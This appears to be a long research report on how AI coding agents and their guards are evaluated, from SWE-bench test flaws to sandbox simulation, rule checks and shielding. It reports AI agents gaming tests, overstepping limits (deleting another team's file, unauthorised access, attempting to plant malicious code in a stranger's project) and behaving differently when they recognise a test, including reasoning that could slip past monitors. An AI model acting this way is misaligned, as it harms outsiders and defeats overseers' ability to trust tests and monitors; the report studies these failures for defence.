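Much of the evidence about AI-written code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real issues (reported bugs and requests) in open-source projects. As Epoch AI explains, the agent receives an issue and the code from before the human fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark then runs tests that failed before the human fix, which should now pass, and tests that already passed, which should still pass. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked.

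The projects' own developers wrote these tests, each to check one particular fix. In one task, the agent has to send a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The project's test used the password "secret". In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 patches that passed this test but would fail if the password were stored as a number.

The team strengthened the benchmark's tests in two stages. A language model first wrote tests for the lines of code that each fix affects. Another step then produced incorrect patches that still passed, and the model wrote more tests to catch them. The 30 leading agents had submitted 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

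Stronger tests can also reject correct patches. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found 53 with new tests that required some incidental detail of the human fix. They corrected these tests before the recount. Even if those 53 tasks are left out, 1,683 patches are still rejected, or 15% of the total, so over-strict tests of this kind explain only a small part of the result. Of 100 rejected patches that the team examined by hand, 47 had faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

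The earlier *UTBoost* (2025) rejected far fewer patches with its added tests, but it also found mistakes in the program that reads the test results. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies and benchmarks, reports that correcting that program alone changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified. Similarly, a fault in IronFleet's build tool led it to approve programs after the prover had crashed.

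Another way to find wrong patches is to run the agent's patch and the human one on the same inputs and look for differences. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) applies this method to 877 passing patches. The method flagged 260 of them. Running all the projects' own tests, not just the selected ones, exposed only 68. A difference doesn't always mean the agent's patch is wrong, however. Of 77 flagged patches the researchers examined, 22 were certainly wrong, 4 were correct and 51 remained uncertain, often because the issue did not specify what should happen.

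Failed tests can mislead too. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two reasons, which it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Models had probably seen some of the tasks and solutions in training, and some of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had audited the 27.6% of the benchmark's 500 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions.

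OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, others were too weak, and some task descriptions omitted things the tests required. The audit also reports that leading models' pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A high score on either benchmark is still good evidence that a model can do a lot of programming, but a difference of a few points between two models means little.

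### Would the maintainers accept the code?

A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, can reject a patch that does what the issue asks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers to review patches for three of SWE-bench's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. METR did not tell them who had written each patch.

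The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection partly reflects one reviewer's taste. METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, and the maintainers accepted between a third and a half of the passing patches.

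Some rejections concerned only style or the project's conventions, but in others the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any patch the maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to acceptance. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores. Minor objections therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

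The comparison with humans is unequal because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas the human patches had already been reviewed. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old. FrontierCode is a benchmark meant to test whether code is fit to merge. AI Beat (2026) reports that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 51.8% of the benchmark's 150 tasks and 13.4% of the hardest 50. This is a second-hand report on different tasks, but it suggests that the gap had not closed by June 2026.

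### Passing the tests without doing the task

The wrong patches described so far could all be honest mistakes. But an agent can also pass the tests in a way it has reason to know the user doesn't want, which researchers call reward hacking.

It is hard to measure how often this happens, because a cheat that works looks like a success. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) solved this in *ImpossibleBench* by making honest success impossible. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. If a correct function returns 4 for some input, the altered test might require 5. The agent had instructions to follow the description and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass violated those instructions.

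In the "one-off" version, the team changed one expected result. In the "conflicting" version, it kept the original test and added one that contradicted it. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench.

The three-quarters figure for GPT-5 does not measure how often it cheats on ordinary work. The agent could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed, so it was under repeated pressure that it would not face in an ordinary task with correct tests. Some agents may also have trusted the test over the description, as a human programmer sometimes would. The results do show that a passing suite is poor evidence that code is correct when the agent can see the tests and the tests are wrong.

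The rate depended heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's rate was 92% under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict prompt with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. The strict prompt was less effective on SWE-bench, but giving models a formal way to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's rate there from 54% to 9% and the rate of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. This option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

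In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers current models on ordinary tasks. It measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The table lists some of the 20 models.

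| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The order of neighbouring models in the table is uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which spans nearly the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, so a team that relies on tests takes a much greater risk with some models than with others.

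Gray Swan defines cheating to include overstepping a boundary as well as passing tests dishonestly. For example, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file another team was using. Gray Swan's cheating rates therefore cannot be compared with those from ImpossibleBench, and they do not show how often a model's passing code is wrong. A low rate could also be partly due to the model detecting that it is being tested. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

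Agents that work together can pick up cheating from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. A guard that blocks a dishonest patch may therefore also need to hide it from the other agents.

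### What a reviewer adds and misses

A reviewer can ask whether the patch does what the user meant, whether others can maintain the code, and whether the agent changed anything it was not asked to change. Tests rarely cover unrequested changes because people don't usually write tests for changes they don't expect.

Reviewers do raise these matters. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) compares comments on 2,035 accepted and 483 rejected pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Comments on documentation and style were more common on the accepted ones, presumably because reviewers ask for polish only when the main idea works. Comments asking to undo a change were more common on the rejected ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

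But reviewers' attention is limited. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorts 600 rejected pull requests from agents by the reason for rejection. Reviewers had abandoned 228 of them (38%), while problems in the code accounted for 133 (22%). So a rejection is often not evidence that the code was bad. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-written pull requests received no review, and another in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code.

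Reading the code is also slow. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), almost half of the agents' fixes were rejected. When the fix itself was inadequate, reviewers had to read a median of 103 changed lines to find out. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists changes too large to review among the reasons for rejection.

Reviewers can also miss errors that a test would find. Wu, Feng and colleagues describe an experiment that ran random tests on 257 patches that earlier researchers had labelled correct. The tests flagged 16 possible errors in the labels, of which ten were real and six were false alarms. Reviewers also disagree with one another. In another study, 35 professional developers judged 189 patches, with five developers assigned to each patch, and all five agreed on only 118.

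An AI reviewer costs less but can miss cheating. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in the records of successful runs. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the LiveCodeBench tasks, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, partly because they accepted plausible excuses that the agent had written. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

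### Hidden tests, general properties and separate authors

An agent cannot tailor its code to tests it cannot see. In the ImpossibleBench experiments, hiding the tests cut the cheating rate to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which could be solved without cheating, because tests help agents understand what the user wants. With read-only tests, the agents solved more of these tasks than with hidden tests, but some cheating remained. A compromise is to show the agent some tests and use others, kept hidden, to decide whether to accept the code.

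The final tests, including their results, have to stay hidden from the agent. Wu, Feng and colleagues point out that an agent has already used the test if it revises its code after learning only whether it passed. An independent check then requires a new set of tests.

**Generated properties.** A property is a condition that should hold for many inputs, so nobody has to work out each expected result. For example, any 400 consecutive years should contain exactly 97 leap years. A computer can check this from thousands of random starting years, and the faulty function above would fail every time because it counts 100.

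Almost any program should run without crashing or misusing memory. Opad, a tool that Wu, Feng and colleagues discuss, checks patched programs only for these two faults, and it rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labelled wrong. When they built it into an automatic repair system, however, the system correctly fixed only one more bug, because filtering out bad patches does not by itself produce good ones.

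A generated property can also be wrong. A tool that derives its expectations from the existing program may treat a bug as correct and then reject the fix. Some of the AI-written specifications for C programs treated bugs as correct in this way. More checking also leaves less time to search for a fix. In one experiment with small programs, larger test suites prevented some wrong patches but led to fewer correct ones within the time limit.

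**Separate authors.** If one model misreads an issue and then writes both the code and the tests, the tests can share the mistake. Wu, Feng and colleagues report a study of 449 tasks in which agents used AI-written tests to judge their patches. Some of the patches that passed then failed tests that the agents had not seen:

| Model | Failed hidden tests, first version | Failed hidden tests, after revision |
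|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Revising the code against the visible tests made a pass less trustworthy, but it also increased the number of patches that passed both sets of tests, from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o.

AI-written tests are also poor at distinguishing correct patches from incorrect ones. The SWEPatchTest benchmark measures this with 619 tasks and more than 82,000 patches. The best system wrote tests that failed on the original bug and passed on the human fix in 59% of tasks. Its tests met that standard and also classified every sampled patch correctly in only 9% of tasks. This second standard is very strict, because one misclassified patch fails the whole task. The "correct" labels also come from the original benchmarks' own tests, which are imperfect.

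If a different model or a person writes the tests, they are less likely to repeat a mistake made by the agent that wrote the code. But both writers still need a clear description of the task. *Agentless: Demystifying LLM-based Software Engineering Agents* classifies 10% of the 300 task descriptions in SWE-bench Lite as lacking necessary information, such as an exact name or message that the hidden tests required. An agent could solve the underlying problem and still fail the tests because it chose a different name.

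## What if the thing being simulated can tell?

Harmless behavior in a simulation is evidence about real use only if the program behaves the same way in both. Some programs detect the simulation and stay harmless until it ends, so a test can mislead even when it measures exactly the right thing. This is a different problem from an agent that passes tests without doing the task by exploiting what the tests leave out.

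Environment awareness is the ability of a program or model to distinguish a test or simulation from real use and act differently in each. If a program recognises a sandbox but behaves there as it would anywhere else, its awareness does not weaken the evidence from the test.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose that a simulating guard catches 90% of the harmful actions that behave consistently, but that 30% of all harmful actions stay harmless under simulation. Of 1,000 harmful actions, 700 show their effects and the guard catches 630 of them. It misses the other 70 and all 300 that hide, so it catches 63% overall:

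catch rate = *c* × (1 − *h*) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63

Here *c* is the catch rate for consistent actions and *h* is the share of harmful actions that hide.

Each approval also becomes less reliable. If 1 in 100 proposed actions is harmful and the guard never blocks a harmless one, about 1 in 990 approved actions is harmful without hiding, compared with about 1 in 270 with hiding.

Repeating the simulation barely helps. Even if a second run caught 90% of the consistent actions that the first one missed, the overall rate would rise only to 69.3%, and no number of repetitions could bring it above 70%. The designers also cannot estimate *h* from the simulated runs alone, because a harmful action that causes no harm in simulation looks the same there as a harmless one.

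The risk depends on what the guard does after a harmless trial run. A wallet simulates a transaction and then executes it separately, so a contract that detects the simulation can wait for the real execution to do harm. Caper keeps the result of its trial run, so a program that does no harm there can do damage only by running again elsewhere or by leaving behind something that acts later.

### Malware and diesel engines

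Security companies run suspicious files in sandboxes, so malware writers have a strong reason to hide what their programs do. *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (Maffia, Nisi and colleagues, 2021) analysed 183,340 Windows programs, including harmless ones for comparison. More than 40% of the malware collected in 2020 used at least one known method of evading analysis, up from about 30% in 2016.

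Neither figure estimates *h*, because the count includes methods that obstruct a human analyst as well as those that recognise a sandbox, and an attempt to hide may not succeed. The team's tool could also detect only publicly documented methods. The study is good evidence that evasion is common among people with a motive for it, but most commands a coding agent proposes do not come from such people.

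A guard that blocked every program for inspecting its surroundings would raise many false alarms. Maffia and colleagues found that ordinary software commonly uses four of the supposedly evasive methods for legitimate purposes. They also found that malware had become less likely to check for virtual machines, probably because many companies now run their real servers on them, and malware that avoided virtual machines would miss those valuable targets.

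In 2023, researchers at the wallet company ZenGo found that malicious code could tell leading transaction simulators apart from the live blockchain, and most of the vendors fixed this quickly, according to The CyberWire's *Transaction simulation exploitation*.

In the best-known case, Volkswagen's software detected when a diesel car was undergoing an official emissions test and adjusted the engine so that it passed. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount, according to Jeff Williams of the security company Contrast Security, quoted in The CyberWire. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring exhaust from cars on ordinary roads. More precise laboratory instruments would not have helped, since the emissions in the laboratory really were low.

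### AI models that recognise a test

When a guard tries out an agent's command in a sandbox, it simulates only the command, which the agent has proposed for real. Whether an agent can tell it is being tested matters more in the tests that developers run before release, because the results influence how much freedom the agent gets.

Recent models often recognise such tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks, uses tools that read the model's internal activity to score test awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the awareness was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits reached that level, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema objects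 that the card barely indicates whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A model might act more carefully because it thinks someone is watching, or more recklessly because it thinks the situation isn't real.

A model can also say that it is in a test without changing what it does, or change what it does without saying so. Researchers can separate what a model says from what it does by changing what they tell it and measuring its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. The only change was to add a line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour.

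| Model | Cheated without the line (%) | Cheated with the line (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34 | 7 |

If the unlabelled task represented real use, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would reveal only about a fifth of its cheating. That assumption is far from certain. The task was such an obvious trap that the model may have suspected a test even without the line, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Still, Fable 5.2 cheated on almost none of the other traps and did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. The 4.1% cheating rate that Gray Swan measured for the same model may therefore underestimate its cheating in real work.

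OpenAI's Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction when they studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they report that all six models made the right decision less often in safety tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

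In a further experiment, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned agents' behaviour as well as the test itself. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use. A test can therefore also make an agent look less safe than it is, and this was the usual error for the models that Hsu and Arnesen studied.

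### Real people mistaken for part of a test

The opposite mistake, taking a real environment for a simulated one, is more dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network with access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run it tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project, while describing the people involved as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

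*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's full technical report, tested whether the model attacked because it took the target for a simulation. The team replayed the incident with simulated tools and edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the summary also contained an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

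If the model's stated view of the target had driven its behaviour, the attacks should have declined as that view changed. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, every clearly invalid argument they found supported the maintainer being simulated. This explanation is less certain than the behaviour, because it relies on the models' written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what produced the actions.

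The team then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security exercises. The first column of figures gives the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The second gives the share in which its reasoning correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

| Model | Attempted attack (%) | Stated that tool results were fabricated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60 | under 10 |
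| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | under 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | under 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | under 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | under 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | under 10 |

Mythos 5 attacked most often and rarely stated that its tools were fake, so its attacks are fairly strong evidence about what it might do on a real network. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is harder to interpret because the model might have behaved differently with tools it thought were real, though its attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way.

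The low rates are also ambiguous because models may recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it would behave as intended) in only 2% of runs, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards about the exercise's purpose. A model's silence during a run is therefore weak evidence that it has not recognised a test. The newer Claude models raised the possibility far more often, and they may attack less either because their training improved or because they recognise the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), and Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that their own data cannot settle it.

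GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring either. When it held back, its stated reasons were mostly practical obstacles, while those of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 were mostly harm or the limits of the task. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's reasons might have overcome those obstacles and gone ahead.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has correctly said that nothing is real. Models can also mistake a real system for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did in July, and sometimes they have been told that it is one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real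 internet.

### Why a rule check is less exposed

A conformance guard checks the real action, so its result does not depend on how the agent or its code would have behaved in a sandbox. For example, the online shop's rule against refunds to an unconfirmed card would block such a refund whether or not the agent believed the customer was simulated.

In the incidents above, a rule enforced by the network itself that blocked every connection outside the exercise's own network would also have protected the strangers, whatever the models concluded about them. UK AISI likewise writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. In the four earlier cases, the isolation was only stated in the instructions, and evidently nothing enforced it.

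But a rule check misses any harm that the rules permit, such as the banking agent's unrequested $10,000 payments. A program that hides its effects from a sandbox can pass both the simulation and the rule check if its command is on the permitted list.

Environment awareness can also affect a conformance guard through the people who write its rules. If an agent behaves well in tests because it recognises them, its developers may give it broader permissions than it should have, and the guard will enforce those permissions as written.

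### More realistic tests and observation in real use

One defence is to make the simulation more like real use, so that a program or model has fewer differences to detect. AISI's exercises were realistic enough that most of the eight models produced more statements that the internet services were real than that they were simulated. GPT-6 Astra was the exception, and AISI left it out of the replayed incident because it recognised the simulation too often. Awareness rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so next year's models may recognise simulations that today's models do not.

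Another option is to observe behaviour in real use, as the road measurements did for Volkswagen's cars. This is the only direct way to find out how much a simulation misses. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

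But observation can come too late. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI learned of its incident when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, after the agents had already acted. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and the company found a fourth incident, from January, only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as serious. Finding the problem months later may be of little use if an agent has made a payment or deleted a backup.

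Real-time monitors can block an action before it happens, but UK AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many monitoring methods are new and their limits poorly understood. AI control, the study of safeguards that should hold even if a model is not trying to behave well, depends heavily on such monitors. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

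An agent's false belief about its environment can mislead the monitor as well. In a separate incident at Anthropic, Mythos 5's reasoning also leaned towards treating its targets as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning made the actions look justified.

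## How are the two checks combined, and what gaps remain?

Designers combine the two checks because each can catch problems the other misses. A program that hides its effects from a sandbox may still break a written rule, and a sandbox run may show that a command satisfying every rule deletes 38,000 files. How much protection the combination adds depends on how often both checks fail on the same action.

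### Rules first, then a closer look

The cheapest arrangement settles the clear cases with rules and saves the slower check for the rest. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes how the first version of a guard of that name handles a shell command:

1. A program rewrites the command in a standard form, to undo any disguise.
2. Hand-written rules flag fixed signs of danger, such as `rm -rf /` or an access key written into the code.
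3. A language model judges the commands that remain ambiguous.

The model in step 3 reads the command without running it. Yan's sandbox comes closer to checking a command against rules and then running it as a trial, but the trial shows only whether the command crashed.

This order has a weakness if the rules can approve actions as well as block them. The clean-up command with the empty folder variable matched a permitted form, so a guard that approved it on that basis would have skipped the second check. The same command can also serve good or bad purposes. *AgentTrust* gives the example of `kubectl get secret`, which retrieves stored credentials and can be part of debugging or of a theft. If the rules can only block actions, every action they don't block gets the second check, which is safer but slower.

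### Simulated effects judged by written rules

A guard can also combine the two checks by simulating an action to find its effects, then judging those effects against written rules. Cordon does this with a real trial run of a whole task. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) presents a lighter version, Sentinel, which simulates only the changes that matter to a company's policies.

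Sentinel keeps a graph of the company's people, documents and projects, including facts that the agent does not see, such as who may read a file. In one example, an agent reads an overview written for partners, then a confidential financial report, and tries to email a summary of both to Tom, who works at another company.

1. Sentinel allows both reads and records them.
2. It translates the email into proposed changes to the graph, here a link from each document to Tom.
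3. It adds the links to a temporary layer, which leaves the real graph untouched.
4. It checks the result against seven invariants. The overview passes because partners may read it. The report fails because it is internal and Tom is not.
5. It blocks the email and names the report as the reason.

If a fact is missing from the graph, the guard asks the user instead of deciding. The whole check takes less than a millisecond on a graph of about 100 items.

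Wu and Gong gave five models 60 office tasks that would break a policy and 60 that would not. No attacker was involved, and nothing the agents could read marked a document as restricted. Without a guard, each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the risky tasks. Adding the general policy to the prompt cut violations from 95% to 41%, but the agents still lacked the facts they needed to apply it.

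When Wu and Gong ran Sentinel on the recorded tasks, it blocked 267 of 304 violations and raised 5 false alarms. A filter that searched the visible text for suspicious words and figures also raised 5 false alarms but caught only 122 violations. Sentinel caught more because it used facts beyond the visible text.

Of Sentinel's 37 misses, 24 came from cases that the invariants did not cover, such as sharing part of a folder. The other 13 came from agent behaviour that the team had not foreseen. A more accurate simulation would have prevented few of these. The test also gave Sentinel complete records about every person and document, which few companies have. It did not measure what agents do after an action is blocked.

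### Blocking the way into a dead end

Sometimes an action breaks no rule but makes a later violation unavoidable. A shield is a guard that uses a model of the environment to find and block such actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) applies the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

Suppose that a delivery robot must never run out of power away from its charger. Each minute uses one unit of charge, whether the robot moves one block or waits. A robot that is *d* blocks away with *c* units left can get back exactly when

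*c* ≥ *d*

In this invented case, the robot is three blocks away with four units left:

| Action | New distance | New charge | Can the robot still get back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move farther away | 4 | 3 | No |
| Wait | 3 | 3 | Yes, if it leaves at once |
| Move back | 2 | 3 | Yes |

The shield permits only waiting or moving back. A rule against an empty battery would have allowed the robot to move farther away, after which no action could have kept the battery from running out.

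A computer finds the dead ends by working backwards. It marks every state that violates the specification, then every state where all available actions could lead to a marked one, and repeats this until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state and can substitute a safe one, such as a right turn in the example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The agent and shield together never violate the specification if the model of the environment is right. If a headwind doubled the robot's power use, the robot would need *c* ≥ 2*d*, and a shield computed for calm weather could strand it.

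*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* argues that some model of the environment is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the environment's state. Building one is manageable for a robot on a grid but much harder for a command shell or an office network.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026), formerly called Pro2Guard, instead learns a rough model from recorded runs. It uses this model to estimate how likely the agent is to stay safe if it keeps behaving as it did in those runs. It is not a shield, because it does not compute which actions are permitted.

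For a household agent that must not leave a stove unattended for too long, ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts follows another. In the recordings, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of them, a probability of about 17%. ProbGuard uses such probabilities to calculate the chance that the agent never reaches the unsafe state. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

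In household tests with GPT-4o mini, an older model, the results were:

| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6 | 59.4 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2 | 49.0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4 | 41.1 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2 | 20.3 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6 | 10.4 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1 | 47.7 |

Warning the agent at 0.9 was better on both measures than stopping it at 0.5. This is more encouraging than the result of Zhao and colleagues, whose agents gained little from advice. One possible reason is that ProbGuard warns the agent whether or not it asks.

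Wang, Poskitt and colleagues report warnings up to 38.66 seconds before a violation in simulated driving. They got that figure with a threshold of 0.7, at which the guard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 15.84 seconds and a hundredth of a second before the violation, and the shortest were too late to be useful. They also learned each model from only 30 runs, though they calculate that a formal guarantee on the estimates would take at least 185.

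### A limit that the user sets

A trader on a blockchain exchange can make a trade conditional on its outcome. Suppose a preview shows 2,000 USDC for one ETH. The trader sets a minimum of 1,980 USDC and signs the trade and the minimum together. When the trade runs, the contract compares the amount received with the minimum, much as MetaMask's enforced simulations compare the result with the preview. If the price has fallen and the trade yields only 1,940 USDC, the contract cancels the whole trade.

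In the earlier notation, a trade *a* that runs *k* blocks after the preview, with a minimum of *m*, goes through only if

received(*s*ₙ₊ₖ, *a*) ≥ *m*

This closes the check-to-use gap for the amount received, because the contract checks the actual result in the same indivisible step that finalizes the trade.

The limit protects only the quantity it specifies, so the same transaction could still grant permission to take the trader's tokens later. It also allows any loss that keeps the amount received at or above the minimum, here up to 20 USDC. A tighter limit would reduce that possible loss but cancel more trades when the price moves slightly.

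Ordinary files and tools rarely offer such conditions, but a system can check whether anything relevant has changed since the trial. *TomasuLLM* (2026) describes a system that saves time by running an agent's likely next tool calls in a sandbox. Before using a result, the system checks that the agent has requested that call, that every file the trial read is still the same version, and that any file the trial looked for and did not find is still missing. *AOSpec* (2026) takes a simpler approach, comparing the action and a version number for the whole environment with those from the trial.

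Both systems are designed for speed, not safety, but the same check would catch a stale simulation. It is stricter than the trader's limit because it rejects a trial after any relevant change, even a harmless one. It also works reliably only if the result depends solely on what the trial read, which may not be true if a program checks the time or contacts a server.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes the most ambitious combination. A world model describes the effects of an AI system's outputs, and a specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the model, or puts an upper limit on the probability of failure. The paper argues against relying on tests alone, partly because a system might recognise that it is being tested.

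In one of its examples, an AI system translates a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do the same as the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model defines which inputs can occur and what an attacker can do. The verifier has to show that the translation meets the specification under those assumptions.

The proposal grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box world model is at level 1 out of 5, and a plain-language specification that an AI system interprets is at level 2 out of 7. SafePred relies on both, so it would be near the bottom of each scale. Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above out of 10, while ad hoc testing is at level 1.

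The proposal answers several objections. One is that the world is too complex to model. It replies that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

This is honest but can leave little assurance. If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of no errors is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The proposal also argues that an AI system can only carry out dangerous, complicated plans if the world is predictable enough to model. Even if so, the system's own predictions could be far better than those of any model people can inspect. The proposal accepts that a model of human behaviour may have to trade accuracy for clarity.

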